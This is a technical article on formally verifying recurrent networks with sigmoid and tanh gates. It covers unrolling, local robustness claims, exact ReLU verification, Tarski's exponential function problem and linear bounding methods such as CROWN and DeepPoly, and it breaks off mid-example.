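# Formal verification of recurrent networks with sigmoid and tanh gates

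## Gated recurrent networks and what it means to verify one

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one piece, or frame, at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one frame to the next. The frames may be slices of an audio signal, words of a sentence or daily weather readings. The two best-known designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals to set how much of each passes. Formally verifying such a network means proving, by computation on its trained weights, that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated range, not only for the inputs tested.

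Transformers have displaced recurrent networks in large language models, but LSTMs are still used for long time series and on small hardware. Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience* describes the LSTM-based model behind Google's Flood Hub service, which forecasts the daily flow of rivers around the world. *AIFL* describes a similar LSTM from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, trained on 40 years of data from over 18,000 river basins. In speech recognition, *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) presents a recogniser for ordinary processors with an LSTM in its decoder. GRUs are used in still smaller devices. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) describes a research prototype that detects spoken keywords on a programmable chip. The prototype uses a GRU because an LSTM, though often more accurate, needs more parameters and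 responds more slowly.

### The update equations

The plain recurrent network has one equation for its state and one for its output:

```
hₜ   = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)
F(X) = V·h_T + d
```

Here xₜ is the input frame at time step t, and hₜ is the hidden state after that step. The matrices W, U and V and the vectors b and d hold the trained weights. The weighted sum inside the tanh is called the pre-activation, and tanh maps each of its coordinates separately to a number between −1 and 1. After the last step T, the network uses the final hidden state to compute F(X), a list of one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Because every step uses the same W and U, the network accepts sequences of any length, so *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines it as a map on sequences rather than on vectors of a fixed size.

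A plain cell overwrites its whole state at each step, and in practice it has trouble holding on to information for long. The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state c, and three gates that control what enters and leaves it. In the form that Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, use for their verifier, with the notation adjusted, the equations are:

```
fₜ = σ(W_f·xₜ + U_f·hₜ₋₁ + b_f)       forget gate
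iₜ = σ(W_i·xₜ + U_i·hₜ₋₁ + b_i)       input gate
oₜ = σ(W_o·xₜ + U_o·hₜ₋₁ + b_o)       output gate
gₜ = tanh(W_g·xₜ + U_g·hₜ₋₁ + b_g)    candidate
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ              cell state
hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)                    hidden state
```

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate scales the old cell state: a value of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of it, and a value near 0 erases it. The candidate is the new content on offer at this step, and the input gate sets how much of it joins the cell state. The output gate then sets how much of the cell state, after a tanh, shows in the hidden state. (Some papers call the candidate a "cell gate" or "candidate gate", although it is a tanh output and scales nothing.)

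Cho and colleagues proposed the GRU in 2014. It has no separate cell state and makes do with two gates. *Simplified Minimal Gated Unit Variations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gives the equations with all their biases:

```
zₜ = σ(W_z·xₜ + U_z·hₜ₋₁ + b_z)           update gate
rₜ = σ(W_r·xₜ + U_r·hₜ₋₁ + b_r)           reset gate
ĥₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b)       candidate
hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ ĥₜ            hidden state
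```

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares the update gate to a mixing valve for hot and cold water, because it blends the old state with the candidate, and more of one means less of the other. The reset gate acts earlier, controlling how much of the old state is used to compute the candidate. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014), when the reset gate is close to 0, the unit behaves as if it were reading the first symbol of the sequence.

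The difference between the two designs matters later, when a verifier has to bound every quantity. A GRU state is always a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1, so if it starts in that interval it stays there. The cell state of an LSTM has no such fixed bound. Each step can add almost 1 to its magnitude, so after T steps from a zero start it is only guaranteed to lie between −T and T.

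### Unrolling

A network that feeds its state back to itself contains a loop, and the standard verification methods expect a network without one. For a sequence of known length the loop is easy to remove. Unrolling writes out one copy of the cell per time step and passes the state from each copy to the next. For a plain network and two steps, substitution gives

```
F(X) = V·tanh(W·x₂ + U·tanh(W·x₁ + U·h₀ + b) + b) + d
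```

which is an ordinary feed-forward network with two layers. It has two peculiarities. All layers share the same weights, and fresh input arrives at every layer, whereas, as Ko and colleagues note, earlier verifiers assumed that the whole input enters at the bottom. A proof about the unrolled network also holds for that one length only: a result for seven steps leaves sequences of eight steps open.

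Unrolling the network lets us count the operations a verifier has to handle. Matrix products and sums are linear and cause no loss of precision. The difficult operations are the activations and the products of two varying quantities. An LSTM has five activations per unit and time step (three sigmoids and two tanhs) and three products (forget gate with old cell state, input gate with candidate, and output gate with the tanh of the new cell state). The totals below are for a small network.

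| Cell | Activations per unit and step | Products per unit and step | Total for 32 units over 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 224 activations, no products |
| GRU | 3 | 3 | 672 activations, 672 products |
| LSTM | 5 | 3 | 1,120 activations, 672 products |

The counts depend slightly on how the operations are classified and grouped. At the first step the old cell state is a fixed vector, so 32 of the LSTM's products are rescaled sigmoids. All five LSTM activations sit inside the three products, so a verifier can treat each product and its activations as one function of two variables, which leaves 672 curved surfaces to bound. On either count, none of the functions splits into two linear cases, unlike each neuron in the exact verification of networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, x).

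### The robustness claim

Verifying a network requires a property that someone can write down. Bollig points out that nobody can state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, which rules out the obvious property for an image classifier, and that with such a definition we would hardly need the network. But people can state that small changes to an input should not change the network's answer. This property is called local robustness, and most work on recurrent networks proves it for one input at a time.

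Take a sequence X = (x₁, …, x_T) that the network classifies correctly as class j. An adversary, or plain noise, may replace every frame xₜ by some x′ₜ within distance ε of it. The claim is:

```
for every X′ with ‖x′ₜ − xₜ‖ ≤ ε at each step t,
and for every class k ≠ j:     Fⱼ(X′) > Fₖ(X′)
```

The distance is usually the largest change in any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), and sometimes the Euclidean distance (ℓ₂). Because each frame has its own allowance, the total allowance grows with the length of the sequence. If each of seven frames moves by ε in Euclidean distance, the whole sequence moves by √7·ε, about 2.6ε. Realistic perturbations differ between speech and text, and the claim takes other forms for text.

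The claim concerns infinitely many sequences X′, but it comes down to a few numbers. The correct class stays ahead of class k on the whole range exactly when the smallest value of Fⱼ(X′) − Fₖ(X′) over that range is above zero. Nobody needs to know this smallest value precisely. If a verifier finds any number that is certainly no larger than the smallest value, and that number is positive, the proof for class k is complete. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such lower bounds. (Classifiers often convert scores to probabilities at the end, but the conversion preserves their order, so the raw scores suffice.)

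Some verifiers bound the scores separately instead. Ko and colleagues, like Lin and Hong (2026) in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, compute a lower bound on the correct score and an upper bound on each rival score, then check that the lower bound is larger than every upper bound. This check is valid but can fail unnecessarily, because the two worst cases may belong to different inputs. Suppose the correct score is x + 1 and a rival score is x, with x anywhere between −1 and 1. The correct score can fall to 0 and the rival score can rise to 1, so the check fails, although the correct score is always larger by 1. With a linear output layer, the difference between the scores is a linear function of the final hidden state, so a verifier can bound it directly.

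### Sound and complete verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A sound but incomplete verifier may produce neither a proof nor a counterexample. *FAME* (2026) describes this outcome as a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the computed bounds are too loose to prove it. Lin and Hong's program accordingly returns either "Verified" or "Unknown". Nearly all verifiers for gated networks are sound but incomplete.

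A failed proof therefore does not show that the network is fragile. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to check with a calculator. A single LSTM step has two units and one input x between −1.2 and 1.2. All the pre-activations of the first unit equal x, those of the second equal 0.5x + 1, and the claim is that the second unit's output always exceeds the first's. The initial linear bounds show only that the second output minus the first is at least −0.11, too weak a bound to prove the claim. Evaluating the cell directly shows that the difference is smallest at x = 1.2, where the outputs are about 0.54 and 0.43, so the claim is true with a margin of 0.10. The initial bounds allowed pairs of outputs that no x produces, and some of those pairs violated the claim. Ryou and colleagues completed the proof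 with tighter bounds.

A sound verifier's guarantee covers the network as a mathematical function or as a full-precision model, but a deployed network may round its numbers more coarsely. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits this discrepancy and reports that it misleads every sound verifier its authors know of. The discrepancy matters in practice for recurrent networks on small devices. The engineers of the streaming speech recogniser, for example, split it into three parts partly so that they could reduce the numerical precision of each part, including the LSTM, separately.

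### Certified radius and attack

The certified radius of an input is the largest ε for which a verifier can prove the input robust. Ko and colleagues find it by binary search, raising ε when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails. They cannot solve for ε directly because the linear bounds in the proof change with it. Other papers fix ε and report the certified share, the percentage of correctly classified test inputs that the verifier proves robust at that ε.

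An attack searches, usually by following gradients, for a perturbed sequence that the network gets wrong. If it finds one at distance 0.3, the smallest harmful perturbation is at most 0.3. If it finds none, a harmful perturbation may still exist. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the smallest harmful perturbation, while the certified radius gives a lower bound.

For gated networks, the gap between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation found by an attack can be wide. Ko and colleagues trained an LSTM with 32 units on images of handwritten digits, which it read in seven steps. In the ℓ∞ norm, the certified radius averaged 0.0165 and the perturbation found by their attack averaged 0.2635, sixteen times as large. Their statistical estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation, which carries no guarantee, averaged 0.0924. If that estimate is roughly right, the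 certified radius is five or six times too small and the attack's perturbation is almost three times too large. Finding the true value would take a complete verifier.

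## How ReLU networks are verified exactly, and why sigmoid and tanh gates rule this out

Complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks. They rely on the fact that max(0, x) consists of two straight pieces, whereas sigmoid and tanh have none. When the pre-activation is positive, the ReLU neuron is active and outputs that value unchanged. Otherwise, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0.

### Two cases per neuron

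If we know the case of every neuron in a ReLU network, then each activation is either the identity or the constant 0, so every quantity in the network is a linear function of the input. The conditions that put each neuron in its case are linear inequalities, because they only fix the sign of a pre-activation. If linear inequalities also describe the input range, as they do for the ℓ∞ norm, then finding the smallest value of Fⱼ − Fₖ means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve.

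A network with n ReLU neurons has 2ⁿ ways of assigning a case to each neuron. A verifier can solve one linear program per assignment, discard the many assignments that match no input, and keep the smallest remaining result. This result is exact because every input falls under some assignment and the linear programs involve no approximation.

Suppose a recurrent cell has a single unit, hₜ = max(0, xₜ − hₜ₋₁) with h₀ = 0, both frames range over −1 to 1, and we want to verify that h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 1. Bounding the two states separately gives at most 1 for each, which only shows that the sum is at most 2. Checking all four assignments of active or inactive to the two ReLUs proves the claim.

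| Step 1 | Step 2 | h₁ + h₂ | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) = x₂ | 1 |
| active | inactive | x₁ | 1 |
| inactive | active | x₂ | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The search is always finite, but 2ⁿ grows quickly and already has 91 digits for 300 neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. For any formula of the logic problem 3-SAT, they build a ReLU network that can reach a certain output only if some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Practical verifiers are still slow in the worst case, but they try to skip most of the 2ⁿ combinations.

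The easiest way to reduce the number of cases is to skip neurons whose state is already fixed. Suppose a verifier has computed that a pre-activation lies between l and u for every input in the range. If l is positive, the neuron is always active, and if u is negative, it is always inactive. Only neurons with l < 0 < u need to be split into an active and an inactive case. Each split also narrows the ranges of other neurons and may fix some of them. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons fixed all the others.

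### The mixed-integer encoding

A verifier can hand the whole problem to a general optimiser by giving each undecided neuron a variable z that must be 0 or 1. With pre-activation a, output r and bounds l < 0 < u, the constraints are:

```
r ≥ 0
r ≥ a
r ≤ u·z
r ≤ a − l·(1 − z)
z ∈ {0, 1}
```

Setting z = 1 turns the last inequality into r ≤ a, which together with r ≥ a forces r = a. Setting z = 0 turns the third into r ≤ 0, which forces r = 0. The two settings reproduce the two cases exactly. A problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program. Commercial and free solvers for these existed long before anyone verified a neural network.

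The solver first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program with a looser bound. In the one-unit example, this relaxation gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 5/3, which is better than 2 but not enough for the proof. The solver then fixes one variable at a time. The sum equals x₂ if the neuron at step 2 is active and h₁ if it is inactive. Neither can exceed 1, so these two branches complete the proof without splitting on the neuron at step 1.

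The bounds l and u do not change the exact answer, but wide bounds make the relaxation loose, so the solver has to explore more branches.

### Reluplex and lazy splitting

Katz and colleagues achieved the same saving by extending the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLU neurons directly. Their algorithm, Reluplex, gives each neuron two variables, a for the pre-activation and r for the output, and at first doesn't require that r = max(0, a). It finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, then repairs the neurons that violate this rule. A repair may violate a linear constraint, which the next steps correct. The program splits the problem into an active and an inactive branch only when the same neuron has needed five repairs, a strategy called lazy splitting.

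Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, a prototype of which used 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. One property was that a network's output must never indicate that the way is clear when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in a total of just under eight hours and with 52,080 splits. A harder property took four and a half days and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex still timed out on 4 of 45 networks. For another property, it found a counterexample, an input for which a network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace.

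An exact verifier either proves that no perturbation up to a given size is harmful or finds one that is, so repeated queries can narrow down the size of the smallest harmful perturbation. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues placed it between 0.025 and 0.05, and more queries would have narrowed that range as far as they liked. Ko and colleagues had no such procedure for closing the gap between the largest perturbation they could prove safe and the smallest harmful one found by attack on their digit-recognition LSTM.

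Reluplex is exact as an algorithm, but its implementation rounds numbers for speed and checks the accumulated error at intervals. Katz and colleagues leave for future work a version that guarantees soundness despite rounding.

### Recurrence alone is no obstacle

The case analysis also applies to a plain recurrent network with ReLU in place of tanh, because unrolling the network, with one copy per time step, gives an ordinary feed-forward ReLU network. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, applied this to agents, which are networks that repeatedly observe an environment and act on it. They proved that ReLU recurrent networks and feed-forward networks are equivalent on runs of bounded length, and derived a sound and complete procedure for verifying temporal properties over such runs.

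*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the resulting tool, RNSVerify, which solves the unrolled network as a mixed-integer program. The tool can unroll the network in two ways, called "Input on Start" and "Input on Demand". With Input on Start, the whole sequence enters at the bottom of the network, so extra nodes must carry each later frame up to the layer that reads it. For T frames of m numbers each, this takes m·T(T − 1)/2 extra nodes. Input on Demand feeds each frame in at the layer that reads it, so it needs no extra nodes.

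The number of ReLU neurons in an unrolled network grows with the number of steps. A network with 32 units has 224 over seven steps, fewer than one ACAS Xu network, but 3,200 over 100 steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) identifies this growth as the weakness of unrolling. An earlier method, from *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio), writes the recurrent constraints directly into the mixed-integer program without first building a feed-forward network. The 2025 paper reports that this helps, but that the programs are often still too hard to solve.

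The 2025 method therefore begins with a cheap pass that computes bounds for every neuron at every time step. These bounds fix some of the 0-or-1 variables in advance, and the optimiser deals with the rest. On simulated control tasks, Hosseini and colleagues report speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous best, with exact answers. (They also treat claims about runs of any length, which need invariants.)

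A third exact method computes the set of all states that the network can reach, instead of answering one query at a time. Tran and colleagues extended it to recurrent networks in 2023, using star sets. A star set consists of a centre c, some direction vectors vᵢ and linear constraints on their coefficients:

```
{ c + α₁·v₁ + … + αₘ·vₘ   :   A·α ≤ d }
```

A weighted sum maps a star set exactly to another star set by transforming its centre and directions. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation can be positive or negative within the set, the verifier splits the set along the plane where the pre-activation is zero and sets that coordinate to 0 in the inactive part. In a recurrent network, the verifier must also add the new frame's contribution at each step. When every frame has its own allowance, as in the robustness claim, the new frame can combine with any state reached so far, so adding the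 two sets gives exactly the set of possible results.

Each ReLU can cut a star set in two, so a step with n units multiplies the number of sets by up to 2ⁿ. After T steps there can be 2ⁿᵀ sets, the same worst case as for the unrolled network. A verifier can merge or relax sets to keep the list short, but it is then sound and no longer complete.

### What fails with sigmoid and tanh

The slope of the sigmoid rises steadily until x = 0 and falls steadily afterwards, so it is not constant on any interval. The same is true of tanh. No finite set of linear cases can therefore reproduce either curve exactly. Narrowing a sigmoid neuron's input range brings its curve closer to a line but never makes it one, so the neuron can't be "fixed" in the way that a ReLU neuron can. This is why Ryou and colleagues describe the mixed-integer method for recurrent networks as working only with ReLU.

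One can still write the constraints exactly, but they are no longer linear:

```
y = σ(x)       becomes    y·(1 + eˣ) = eˣ
y = tanh(x)    becomes    y·(e²ˣ + 1) = e²ˣ − 1
p = y·v        (gate times another varying signal)
```

Sigmoid and tanh gates introduce the exponential function and the multiplication of two variables. Multiplication alone would leave the verification problem solvable in principle. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logic, and Bollig notes that later algorithms do it in doubly exponential time. If an LSTM were trained with functions made of a few straight pieces instead of sigmoids and tanhs, its gates would still multiply, but a complete verifier would exist, although it would be far too slow for hundreds of products. Tarski's result doesn't cover the exponential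 function, so it doesn't guarantee a complete verifier for an LSTM with true sigmoids and tanhs.

### Tarski's exponential function problem

Tarski also asked whether his algorithm could be extended to statements that contain eˣ. Nobody has found such an algorithm since the 1950s or proved that none exists, and Bollig's 2026 lecture notes still list the question as open. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in the 1990s that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

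In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that an algorithm for verifying all feed-forward networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations exists if and only if an algorithm for Tarski's problem exists. NLReLU is a less common activation, defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1).

One direction of the proof is short. Replacing each sigmoid and tanh in a verification query with its exact equation, as above, turns the query into a statement in Tarski's extended language, so an algorithm that decides whether such statements are true would also settle the query. The same argument covers gated networks, which the theorem does not mention, because the language already contains multiplication. For any fixed number of steps, the robustness claim for an LSTM or GRU is a statement in this language. A complete verifier for gated networks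 is therefore possible in principle if Tarski's question has a positive answer.

The other direction starts from a hypothetical complete verifier and uses it to decide statements about eˣ. For this, Isac and colleagues have to build the exponential function and multiplication out of activations. The key is the logarithm. For x ≥ 1 it is NLReLU(x − 1), and between 0 and 1 it comes from an identity in which the unwanted terms cancel:

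```
σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x)       for 0 < x < 1
```

The logarithm gives multiplication through ln(a·b) = ln(a) + ln(b), and its inverse gives exponentials. Because the construction needs NLReLU, Isac and colleagues' proof does not show that a complete verifier for feed-forward networks with only sigmoid and tanh would solve Tarski's problem. They say they hope to remove this requirement.

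Gated networks can express the exponential function more directly. Because σ(−x) = 1/(1 + eˣ), the equation σ(−x)·y = σ(x) holds exactly when y = eˣ, so a single product of a gate and an unbounded quantity is enough, without NLReLU. This makes it unlikely that adding gates to a network would make verification easier. It does not prove that verifying the robustness of an LSTM is as hard as Tarski's problem, because a robustness claim is less general and restricts its inputs to a small bounded range.

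The theorem shows that whether verification of sigmoid networks is decidable depends on an open question. It does not prove that the problem is undecidable. Special cases are known to be decidable, including networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids, as Isac and colleagues report.

The open question also has limited practical consequences. A program can cut the input range into smaller and smaller boxes, compute a lower bound on Fⱼ − Fₖ in each box, and evaluate the network at each centre. If the true minimum is positive, the bounds eventually become tight enough to prove the claim. If it is negative, one of the centres is eventually a counterexample. The program runs forever only if the minimum is exactly zero, meaning the two classes tie at the worst input, which would be very unlikely in a trained network. Because of the open question, nobody can promise an answer for every network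 and every claim, but a verifier fails on a typical LSTM because there are too many boxes to check.

### Deciding up to a tolerance

Some solvers avoid the tie by design. dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke published in 2013, accepts constraints with exponentials, products and other smooth functions over bounded ranges, together with a tolerance δ > 0 that the user chooses. For a robustness claim, the question put to the solver is whether some input in the range makes Fⱼ − Fₖ ≤ 0. It gives one of two answers:

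- "Unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists. This answer is exact, and the claim for class k is proved.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that an input exists if every constraint may be off by δ. The input may be a real counterexample or a near miss.

The method cuts boxes as described above and uses interval arithmetic to discard those that cannot contain a solution. It always finishes because it is allowed to stop once the remaining boxes are small enough for the tolerance.

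The claim about the two-unit LSTM step from Ryou and colleagues is true with a margin of 0.10. Suppose the difference between the two outputs is written as one formula in the input x, and δ is set to 0.05. The solver can return "δ-satisfiable" only if the difference falls to 0.05 or less somewhere. It never does, so the solver has to return "unsatisfiable", which proves the claim. The same holds for any true claim when δ is smaller than the margin. The user does not know the margin beforehand, but can lower δ and try again.

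Encodings of larger networks usually introduce a variable for every intermediate quantity, so the tolerance δ applies to each equation separately. A "solution" may then violate the update equations by up to δ at every unit and every step, and the recurrent weights can amplify these errors. In a long unrolled network, such a solution may therefore differ from any real run by more than δ.

The tolerance greatly reduces the worst-case complexity. Isac and colleagues cite a result that computing the range of a network's output up to an error ε is NP-complete for a broad class of activations that includes both sigmoid and ReLU. The approximate problem for smooth networks is thus in the same complexity class as the exact problem for ReLU networks. In practice, the approximate problem is much harder, because a ReLU solver splits each neuron into two cases, while a box-cutting solver splits continuous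 ranges and may have to halve each one many times. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and halving each range just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Solvers use more efficient cuts than this, but the number of dimensions remains the problem.

### Replacing the curve with straight pieces

One objection is that verification need not be exact in this sense, because enough short line segments can approximate a smooth curve to any desired precision, and each segment is a linear case. Hosseini and colleagues use this argument to call their method's restriction to piecewise-linear systems insignificant. They list LSTMs among the models that their formulation can accommodate, but their experiments use plain recurrent networks.

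Before Reluplex, according to Katz and colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella (2010, 2012) replaced sigmoids with piecewise-linear functions, passed the result to a general solver and refined the pieces whenever the solver returned a false counterexample. Their method could handle at most 20 hidden neurons. Solvers have improved greatly since then, so the number of pieces is a better guide to what is feasible now than that limit.

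If a segment of width w joins two points of a curve f, the gap between the segment and the curve is at most w²·max|f″|/8, where f″ is the second derivative. For tanh, the largest value of |f″| is 4/(3√3), about 0.77. To keep the error at 0.001 on the range from 0 to 2:

```
w ≤ √(8 × 0.001 / 0.77) ≈ 0.102
2 / 0.102 ≈ 19.6,  so 20 equal pieces
```

Choosing the widths to suit the curvature lowers the number of pieces to about 15. The sigmoid is flatter than tanh and needs 28 equal pieces on the range from −4 to 4.

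Those figures are for one activation, and the LSTM with 32 units and seven steps has 1,120. With 20 pieces each, there are 20¹¹²⁰ possible assignments, or about 2⁴⁸⁴⁰, compared with 2²²⁴ for a plain ReLU network of the same size and length. As with ReLU, a good solver would visit only a tiny fraction of the assignments, but the search space is far larger.

The gate products then need the same treatment, because linear cases for the activations do not make y·v linear. On a rectangle with sides w₁ and w₂, the best linear approximation of a product is off by w₁·w₂/4 at the corners. For a gate between 0 and 1 and a tanh output between −1 and 1, an error of 0.001 requires 500 rectangles. An old identity is cheaper:

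```
y·v = ((y + v)² − (y − v)²) / 4
```

It replaces the product with two squares, each of a single variable, and each square needs 24 pieces for the same precision. Products can therefore still be approximated, but each one adds two more curves to approximate, and the LSTM has 672 products. Those that involve the cell state need even more pieces, because the cell state can go outside the range from −1 to 1.

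Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the recurrent weights entering each unit of a plain tanh network have absolute values that add up to 2, and every activation introduces an error of 0.001. The accumulated error can double at each step before the next 0.001 is added, so the worst-case total after seven steps is 0.127. A verifier that ignores this error proves a claim about the approximate network rather than the original. To make the proof valid for the original, it must attach an error band to every segment and carry the bands through to the output. The result is sound, but the verifier cannot decide a claim whose margin is smaller than the accumulated error, which more segments can reduce but not eliminate.

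The count is lower when perturbations are small. If the perturbation keeps a pre-activation within an interval of width 0.1 or less, one segment approximates tanh to within 0.001, so there are no cases to split. The segment and its error band give one linear function below the curve and one above it. Most verifiers for gated networks use such linear bounds from the start and choose them much more carefully than by drawing a chord.

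Much of the method for verifying ReLU networks therefore still works with sigmoid and tanh gates. Unrolling works as before, weighted sums remain exact, and tighter ranges for the pre-activations still give tighter results later in the network. Splitting a neuron's input range also still reduces the approximation error, but less effectively. Splitting a ReLU neuron's range at zero removes all of its error, whereas halving a tanh neuron's range divides the worst-case error by four. Each half can be split again, but no finite number of splits removes the error completely.

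## Linear bounds for a single sigmoid or tanh

For an activation f whose pre-activation x lies between l and u, a verifier that uses linear bounds looks for slopes and intercepts that satisfy

```
k_L·x + b_L  ≤  f(x)  ≤  k_U·x + b_U       for every x from l to u
```

The verifier then works with the lines instead of the curve. The lines only need to bound the curve inside the range, so a narrower range allows lines closer to the curve.

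### Chords and tangents

Sigmoid and tanh are convex (they bend upwards) for negative x and concave (they bend downwards) for positive x. A chord between two points of a convex curve lies above it and a tangent lies below it. On a concave curve the two swap roles. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this into rules for a verifier called CROWN:

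- If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on the whole range. The lower line is the chord between the two endpoints, and the upper line is a tangent at any point of the range.
- If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex. The chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line starts at the left endpoint of the curve and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve at some d ≤ 0.

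When the range does not cross zero, the tangent at the midpoint leaves the smallest area between the line and the curve. The area under a line over a fixed range is the width times the line's height at the midpoint, and an upper line can't be lower than the curve there. For tanh from 0.5 to 1.5, the chord and the midpoint tangent are at most 0.09 apart, while the curve rises by 0.44.

### Finding the tangent point

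When the range crosses zero, the upper line has to pass through (l, f(l)) and also have the same slope as the curve at d. This gives one equation with one unknown:

```
(f(d) − f(l)) / (d − l)  =  f′(d)        with d ≥ 0
```

The equation has no simple closed-form solution for sigmoid or tanh, so CROWN uses binary search. For d > 0, the difference f(d) − f(l) − f′(d)·(d − l) increases with d. The program starts with an interval on which this difference changes sign, tests the midpoint and keeps the half where the sign changes. Halving the interval from 0 to 2 twenty times locates d to within two millionths.

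The search returns a small interval around d, and the verifier can safely use its lower end. Because f′(d) falls as d grows, the lower end gives the line from the left endpoint a slope slightly too large. If the slope were slightly too small, the line would cut through the curve.

When d is greater than u, the chord is a valid upper line, and CROWN uses it. For tanh with l = −2, the tangent line from the left endpoint touches the curve at d ≈ 0.770 regardless of u, so CROWN uses the chord for the range from −2 to 0.5.

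For tanh from −2 to 2, the slope at the tangent point is about 0.5815. By symmetry the lower line has the same slope and touches the curve at −0.770:

```
0.5815·x − 0.199  ≤  tanh(x)  ≤  0.5815·x + 0.199
```

The band between the lines is 0.398 high everywhere. Constant bounds, which only record that the output lies between −0.964 and 0.964, leave a band 1.928 high. The lines are closer together because they keep the link between input and output, so a low x implies a low tanh(x). But they are less accurate at the ends. At x = 2 the upper line reaches 1.36, which tanh never reaches.

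### Comparison with ReLU

ReLU bounds need no search. For l < 0 < u, the upper line is the chord and the lower line is any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1:

```
a·x  ≤  max(0, x)  ≤  u·(x − l) / (u − l)        with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1
```

CROWN sets a to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

On a range as wide as −2 to 2, tanh is easier to enclose than the ReLU. The closest parallel lines that enclose the ReLU are 1 apart vertically, compared with 0.398 for tanh, although both outputs span about 2. The ReLU is easier to enclose only on ranges that do not cross zero, where it is linear and tanh is not.

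### CROWN, DeepZ and DeepPoly

A verifier can also avoid the equation by using looser lines. DeepZ (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, 2018) encloses the network's values in a zonotope, a set described by a centre plus shared noise terms. This forces the two lines to be parallel. DeepZ also requires that the lines do not enlarge the neuron's output range, so the upper line must pass through the right endpoint and the lower line through the left one. The largest slope that is always safe is then the smaller of f′(l) and f′(u). DeepPoly, from the same group in 2019, allows two different slopes and uses the chord where it is valid, but keeps DeepZ's slope for ranges that cross zero.

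The height of the band for tanh depends strongly on this choice and on the width of the range:

| Range of x | Constant bounds | DeepZ and DeepPoly | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.523 | 0.683 | 0.109 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.928 | 1.645 | 0.398 |
| −4 to 4 | 1.999 | 1.988 | 0.825 |

Every method gives loose bounds on wide ranges. Doubling the width of the range [−1, 1] makes CROWN's band almost four times as high. Ranges become wide when errors from earlier parts of the network accumulate.

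These methods worked well on feed-forward networks. On a digit classifier with three layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN's certified radius in the ℓ∞ norm averaged 0.0212 with sigmoid, 0.0118 with tanh and 0.0258 with ReLU. The networks were trained separately, so the smaller radius for tanh may mean that the tanh network is less robust rather than that its bounds are looser. Each bound took about 1.8 seconds for sigmoid and tanh and 1.4 seconds for ReLU. Bounding a tanh network with six layers of 2,048 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

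By 2018, linear bounds could be computed for smooth activations. Zhang, Weng and colleagues name LSTMs as a reason for going beyond ReLU, but their experiments cover only feed-forward networks. Bounding the products in a gated network requires planes over two variables instead of lines over one.

### When closer lines give a worse bound

Choosing the lines with the smallest area seems the obvious policy, but it can make a proof fail. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1 and feed two sigmoid neurons. The claim is that one output score always exceeds the other, and the difference between the scores works out as

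```
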